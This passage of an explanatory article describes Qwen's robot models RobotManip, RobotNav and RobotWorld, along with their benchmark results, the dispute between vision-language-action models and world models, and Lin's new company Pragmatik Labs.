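Results also varied widely around the average. RobotManip succeeded every time at four tasks, including stacking bowls and turning on a tap, and failed every time at eight. One of the eight was watering a potted plant, probably the closest task to Lin's example of pouring tea. Its process score there was only 9, though none of the four rivals completed the task either. It succeeded in 30% of attempts at pouring chips onto a plate, a task the rivals failed every time.

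Two other findings bear on problems that Lin or his fellow panellists had raised. On a real ALOHA robot, RobotManip was told to stack a bowl on either the left or the right one and did so correctly in all ten attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in one. RobotManip also retried failed actions without prompting, and in one case put an object in the bin on the third attempt after dropping it twice. Yuan and colleagues suspect it learned this from recordings of people correcting their own mistakes, but they didn't measure how often it recovered. On RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen test, it completed only 14.9% of the long tasks missing from its training, although the next-best model managed 5.4%.

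### RobotNav and RobotWorld

RobotNav comes closest to the foundation agent in Lin's October post. The Qwen team built a navigation system around it in which a larger model, Qwen3.6-Plus, plans the search. If someone asks a question that requires exploring a building, the planner breaks the search into steps, calls RobotNav for each one and records what it has found, such as which areas it has already searched. RobotNav takes the camera images and returns eight points for the robot to pass through, with the direction to face at each.

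The planner can also change how much RobotNav relies on older images. Following a person depends on the latest images, while looking for lost keys requires a record of where the robot has been. At one setting, the newest image gets about 7.4 times as much of the model's input budget as the oldest.

On RxR, a test of following directions through unfamiliar simulated buildings, RobotNav reached the goal 76.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Qwen-VLA. With the planner, it beat the best previous method by 10.8% on HM-EQA, a test of answering questions by exploring, according to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*. These results support Lin's idea that tools and memory help an agent in physical surroundings, but only for navigation, where mistakes are easier to correct than in tasks like pouring tea.

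Given an image and a written instruction, RobotWorld generates a video of what should happen next. It doesn't control a robot directly. The Qwen team trained it on about 8.6 million pairs of video and text, covering robot arms, driving and indoor navigation. In the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), the team proposes using it to create training data, test robot models without a robot, and help plan actions. RobotWorld ranked first on EWMBench and DreamGen Bench, but these tests score the generated videos, not whether a real robot could perform the actions shown.

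### The dispute over VLA models and world models

Qwen worked on both sides of a disagreement among roboticists. Some, like Chen Jianyu of Robot Era, prefer world models, which learn from video how cups tip and liquids spill. Such a model could predict what an action would do before the robot moves. Words convey this kind of knowledge poorly, since "pour the tea" leaves out almost everything about how the pot should move.

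In the Qwen-VLA paper, Alibaba Cloud favours VLA models, calling them "a practical path toward embodied intelligence". It argues that a robot has to understand what people want and then produce movements its body can carry out, and that a VLA model learns both together. When a world model predicts a video, the robot still has to work out how to move. According to *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), world models that follow language instructions often need an extra component for this, and may produce videos that look good but break the laws of physics.

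RobotManip's results on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the original LIBERO tasks, help show which abilities come from a backbone trained on images and text and which come from robot data. Without robot pretraining, the model coped well with new wording, lighting and backgrounds, but it succeeded only 44.9% of the time when the arm started in an unfamiliar position. With robot pretraining, that rose to 75.5%. This supports the critics' view that general knowledge of language and images doesn't teach a model to control a body. It also shows that a VLA model can learn much of this control from recorded movements, without having to generate video.

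Qwen's VLA models have done better in direct comparisons so far. On DOMINO, Qwen-VLA narrowly beat LingBot-VA, which combines world modelling with action. On LIBERO-Plus, the best version of RobotManip scored 91.4%, against 82.2% for Cosmos-Policy, a video model adapted to control robots. But these systems differ in their training data as well as their design, so the results can't show which approach is better.

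The two approaches may also merge. Alibaba Cloud's researchers list world modelling among their plans and suggest that a future model could predict images and actions together. This would add image prediction to a VLA model instead of replacing the model.

In *RoboHarness* (2026), general-purpose models, including Qwen3.8-27B, control a robot through a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The models had no robot training data, yet the paper reports that a simple harness outperformed VLA models and world-action models. This approach is closer to Lin's comparison with coding than Qwen-VLA is, because the general model needs no training on robot movements. However, the Qwen3.8-27B trial tested whether the robot could lift something by 5 centimetres, which is much easier than most of RoboChallenge's tasks.

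### Pragmatik Labs

Lin's new company, Pragmatik Labs, became public in August 2026. Its stated aim is to research agents "across digital and physical worlds", which continues the idea in his October post. The wording covers software agents as well as robots, so it doesn't commit the company to building a robot or even a model like Qwen-VLA.
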